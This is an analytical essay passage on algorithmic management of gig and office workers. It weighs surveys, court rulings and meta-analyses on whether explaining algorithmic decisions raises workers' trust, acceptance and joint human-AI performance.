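An adequate explanation gives a worker enough detail to check the facts and respond. If a platform told a driver only, "We closed your account because our system detected irregular trips," he could not answer. If it told him, "On 12 March you accepted nine trips and cancelled each of them after the passenger had paid a fee," he could check his records and reply that his phone had crashed that evening.

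The rulings show what determined drivers with organised support can obtain, and that the process is slow. They provide little evidence of how the average driver would react to an explanation, because people who sue are likely to be angrier than most, and a driver who has lost his income may reject even a complete and accurate explanation of the decision.

### Wolt's description of its own algorithm

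The delivery company Wolt publishes a transparency report on how its software offers orders to couriers. The report is a global explanation that couriers can read without going to court. The Finnish ruling KHO 2025:41 also involved Wolt, but it was about whether couriers are employees, so it does not establish whether Wolt describes its algorithm correctly.

Couriers can compare such a description with what happens on their phones, but one person's experience is a poor test. Suppose a platform states that turning down an order has no effect on later offers. A courier who turns down three orders and then waits 40 minutes may believe that he is being penalized. He may be right, or few people may have been ordering food at the time. He can't tell which from the report, because the company wrote it and he can't see the data behind it.

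Couriers could learn more by pooling their records. If 200 of them noted their waiting times for a month, they could compare waits after refused and accepted orders in the same district at the same hour. Average waits of 12 minutes in both cases would support the company's description. Average waits of 20 minutes after a refusal and 12 after an acceptance would give the couriers good reason to ask for a better explanation, though the company might reply that couriers who refuse orders tend to wait in quieter streets.

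## Surveys and meta-analyses

Couriers who pool their records can check one company's account of its app, but surveys and meta-analyses provide broader evidence than a single company, experiment or court case. Surveys alone can't show that explanations cause acceptance, however, and the meta-analyses of AI cover many subjects besides personnel decisions, including fake hotel reviews and photographs of birds.

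### What managers report

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) presents a survey of managers in six countries. The OECD asked them whether they agreed with statements about the safe and ethical use of software that automates the coordination of work. Nearly two-thirds of managers whose firms used such software had observed at least one problem. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), followed by the inability to follow the tool's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%).

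The 27% figure probably understates how many managers don't understand their tools, because managers who wrongly think they understand them wouldn't report a problem. Kalff and Simbeck found such misplaced confidence among HR managers.

About 60% of managers said the tools had improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information, speed and autonomy. The survey percentages don't establish how many of them also couldn't follow the tool's logic and would therefore be accepting a tool they don't understand. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 27% of managers.

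Managers are a less reliable source on what their staff experience. Almost two-thirds said their firms consulted workers or their representatives about the tools. But TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement from the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, points out that these consultations mostly involved managers, so a manager could truthfully report a consultation that other workers had not heard of.

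### What workers know and what they want

Surveys disagree widely about how common algorithmic management is. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) compares a Eurobarometer average of 51.3% with a 2024 survey of European enterprises that put the share of firms at 14.5%. The OECD's European figure of 79% is higher still, partly because its definition was broad. The surveys also differed in whom they asked and what they asked. Before comparing attitudes to "AI management", readers therefore need to know whether respondents were thinking of software that plans shifts or software that can dismiss them.

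Many workers don't know whether their employer uses such tools. *Algorithmic Management* (Holubová, 2022) reports a survey of 1,395 respondents, of whom one-third knew of such tools at their workplace, one-third believed there were none, and the rest didn't know. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the proportions may have changed. But any study of how transparent workers find their employer's tools leaves out workers who have never noticed the tools, and those workers may have received the least information.

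Workers in Holubová's study also called for more action to make algorithmic management transparent. This doesn't show that they would accept its decisions once they knew the reasons, because some people want reasons in order to challenge a decision.

Most applicants may want explanations even if explanations increase acceptance only slightly. In an invented example, 850 of 1,000 rejected applicants say in a survey that an employer should explain its decision. The employer sends all 1,000 a link to an explanation, and 450 open it. After reading it, 100 accept a decision they would otherwise have disputed, while 30 find an error and dispute a decision they would otherwise have accepted. Support for explanations is 85%, but the net gain in acceptance is 7 percentage points. The 30 new disputes reduce that gain, but they are also a benefit of the explanation.

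The OECD's *AI and work* summarises separate surveys of workers and employers. Many workers trusted their employers to introduce AI, and training and consultation were associated with better outcomes for workers. However, employers that train and consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways.

Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani (2026), in *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe*, used the AIM-WORK survey to study how algorithmic management affects working conditions, and found large differences between countries. A result from Chinese delivery riders may therefore not hold for German office staff with a works council.

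### Perceived transparency and workers' behaviour

Several studies compare workers' views of an algorithm's transparency with their attitudes or behaviour. Ding (2025), in *Effect of Perceived Algorithmic Transparency on Gig Workers' Resistant Behaviors*, analysed data from 318 gig workers in two stages. Workers who found the algorithm more transparent resisted its management less, and Ding proposes that trust in the algorithm links the two. Similarly, *The algorithmic management paradox*, a research review, reports that truck drivers who found surveillance and performance management more transparent also thought them fairer and were less inclined to quit.

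However, Hu and colleagues found in *Too much light blinds* (2024) that too much information can increase workers' resistance and make a system seem less fair, according to *Beyond the Black Box*, a LAB University of Applied Sciences article about platform work in Finland. The article does not give the study's design or the size of the effect, so readers cannot tell from it whether Hu and colleagues varied the information themselves or only asked workers about it.

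This doesn't necessarily contradict Ding's result, because how much information people receive is different from how transparent a system seems. If a platform sends its couriers a 40-page description of its algorithm, a courier who can't find the rule about refused orders may still call the algorithm opaque.

*The double-edged sword effect of algorithmic transparency* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an empirical study of why gig workers disengage from their work, likewise argues that transparency can have both good and bad effects. This could happen if a clear description of the rules makes earnings more predictable but also shows workers how closely the app watches them.

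van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, examined that second possibility more closely. They surveyed 435 European online crowdworkers in three waves. Their study measured how much surveillance workers perceived, not how transparent they found the platform. Workers who perceived more surveillance had less trust, thought the platform less fair and worried more about privacy. These attitudes in turn predicted whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it.

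The loss of trust and perceived fairness was greater among workers who felt the platform took information about them out of context. For example, software might record a pause as idleness when the worker was reading difficult instructions. Letting the worker add a note about the pause might fix that, but describing the monitoring more fully would not. Oddly, surveillance was less strongly linked to privacy concerns among workers who felt their information was taken out of context. The study measured intentions, not behaviour.

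*Beyond the Black Box* concludes that fairness, not transparency, is the key to making algorithmic management work. Part of its evidence comes from a survey of 40 Wolt couriers, conducted in April 2026 for a bachelor's thesis. Perceived fairness correlated strongly with job satisfaction (r = 0.80). Once the students accounted for fairness, perceived transparency no longer predicted satisfaction.

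That result supports the conclusion less strongly than it seems to. If transparency makes couriers more satisfied by making the platform seem fairer, holding fairness constant will hide that effect. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect of transparency separate from fairness, since a study needs about 194 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2.

### How trust can produce the appearance of transparency

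These correlations may arise because transparency builds trust, but also because trust makes a system seem transparent. A courier who trusts the platform may read a vague message charitably and feel well informed, while a colleague who distrusts it may suspect from the same message that the company is hiding something.

Suppose a platform sends an identical notice to 200 riders, half of whom already trust the company because of how it treated them last year. Their opinions of the notice might look like this:

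| | Find the notice clear | Find it unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Riders who trust the company | 60 | 40 |
| Riders who distrust the company | 40 | 60 |

Of the riders who find the notice clear, 60% trust the company, compared with 40% of the others, a correlation of 0.2. Every rider received the same notice, and their level of trust predated it, so the correlation does not show that clearer notices would raise trust.

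Other causes can produce the same pattern. A rider who earns well may rate the platform highly on everything, including clarity. Riders who get plenty of orders face fewer puzzling decisions, so they have less reason to notice that nobody has explained the algorithm. Some people choose high numbers on questionnaires whatever the question.

Surveying people more than once only partly helps to establish cause and effect. If researchers ask about transparency in March and resistance in May, the answers in May can't have caused those in March, but distrust in February could have caused both. Researchers can do better by measuring trust and perceived transparency in every wave and checking which changes first, although a pay cut between waves could still change both.

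The most reliable solution is to vary the explanation at random, as *Transparency Fallacy* did on a mock work platform. The pop-up about the algorithm made little difference, but a survey of the same workers could easily have suggested that more information about the algorithm would make the platform seem fair.

### The pooled link between explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, selected from 1,305 search results. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call this correlation moderate in the summary and, more accurately, weak in the analysis.

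The narrow interval is for the average correlation, and the range a particular employer should expect is wider. Results differed considerably between studies, and only about a fifth of the variation looked like chance. Based on the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new but similar setting would usually lie between 0.01 and 0.38, so explainability may have almost nothing to do with trust in some settings.

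The paper also reports its main result inconsistently, as 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another, with test statistics that differ by more than a factor of two. It reports that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews, and it is unclear how these yielded correlations comparable with those from questionnaires.

Atf and Lewis sort the studies by theme, algorithm and type of explanation, but don't report how many concerned personnel decisions. Probably few did, because the search covered computer science and would have missed much of the work in management and psychology journals. On job applicants, the 2009 meta-analysis by Truxillo and colleagues is more relevant, although it covers explanations of conventional selection procedures.

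### What a correlation of 0.2 means for an employer

A correlation of 0.196 means that the two measures share about 4% of their variation (0.196 squared). The other 96% of the variation in trust is related to other factors, which might include how accurate people think the tool is and how their employer has treated them before.

The share of variation can make a useful effect sound negligible, so it helps to count people. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 500 of whom trust its promotion tool enough to accept its scores. The company improves its explanations so much that the average employee now finds the tool as clear as only the top sixth did before, an increase of one standard deviation. If trust follows a bell curve, the results would be:

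| Assumed effect of explainability on trust | Employees who trust the tool enough |
|---|---|
| None, because trust shapes perceptions of clarity | 500 |
| Half the pooled correlation | 539 |
| The whole pooled correlation | 578 |
| Bottom of the likely range (0.01) | 504 |
| Top of the likely range (0.38) | 648 |

Even if the whole correlation reflects the effect of explanations, 422 employees would still not trust the tool enough. Whether gaining the trust of 78 more is a good result depends on how much work the explanations take. Rewriting a standard letter would be worthwhile for far fewer, but a company that spends a year rebuilding its software might reasonably expect more. An improvement of one standard deviation is also ambitious, since bar charts raised people's sense of understanding only modestly in the experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues.

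If the tool's scores are often wrong, 78 more people who accept them without question would be a loss.

### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

Explanations may improve performance as well as trust. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

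Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, people would gain 6.4 points from the AI but fall 2.3 points short of the better performer.

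This may help explain why so many managers in the OECD survey thought the tools had improved their decisions. They could be right and still do worse than the tool would alone.

Explanations made no significant difference. Compared with the better performer, the combination scored −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Compared with people alone, it scored 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Both differences slightly favour the conditions without explanations, but they are less than half a percentage point on the same ten-point scale.

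Who was better at the task mattered much more. The combination of person and AI beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People recognised 81% of birds on their own and 90% with the AI. When judging fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to overrule the AI.

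Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. That is sensible if the only goal is average accuracy, but some explanations may work even if the average gain is small. Suppose explanations raise g by 0.5 in the five cases where Fok and Weld found that people could check the AI's answer, and by nothing in the other 24. The average gain would then be 0.09, which Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis could easily have missed. The meta-analysis also mostly compared different experiments, so the tasks with explanations may have been harder.

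The true effects varied widely around the average of −0.23, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. An employer therefore can't use the average to predict what will happen when its own recruiters use its tool.

### A larger review of generative AI

A newer review reaches a more favourable result for explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find studies of people working with generative AI and extract their results. The version of 26 October 2026 contains 1,955 results from 420 papers. A model from another company rechecked the figures from 30 of the papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

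People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, people gained more from the AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because it would pass a strict correction even if the researchers had tested 20 such factors (p < 0.0025).

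A more serious problem is that experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without. Suppose AI raises performance by 0.7 when it is better than the people and by 0.3 when it is not. If 80% of the experiments with explanations use the stronger AI, but only 50% of those without do, the average gains will be 0.62 and 0.50. Explanations will appear to help even though they had no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains where the AI was stronger, and they warn that their comparisons don't establish causes.

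The explanations may also have differed in kind. When a language model helps someone write a report, its explanation can contain facts and arguments that they use in the text. A bar chart next to an applicant's score gives them much less to use. The new review excluded simple predictive models, rule-based aids and simulated AI, so it provides little evidence about a turnover score or the promotion formula. It is more relevant to recruiters who use ChatGPT to draft interview questions or summarise applications.

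Neither review reports what share of its tasks came from HR. In the hiring experiments by Cecil and colleagues, explanations did not significantly improve decisions, which fits the older result better.
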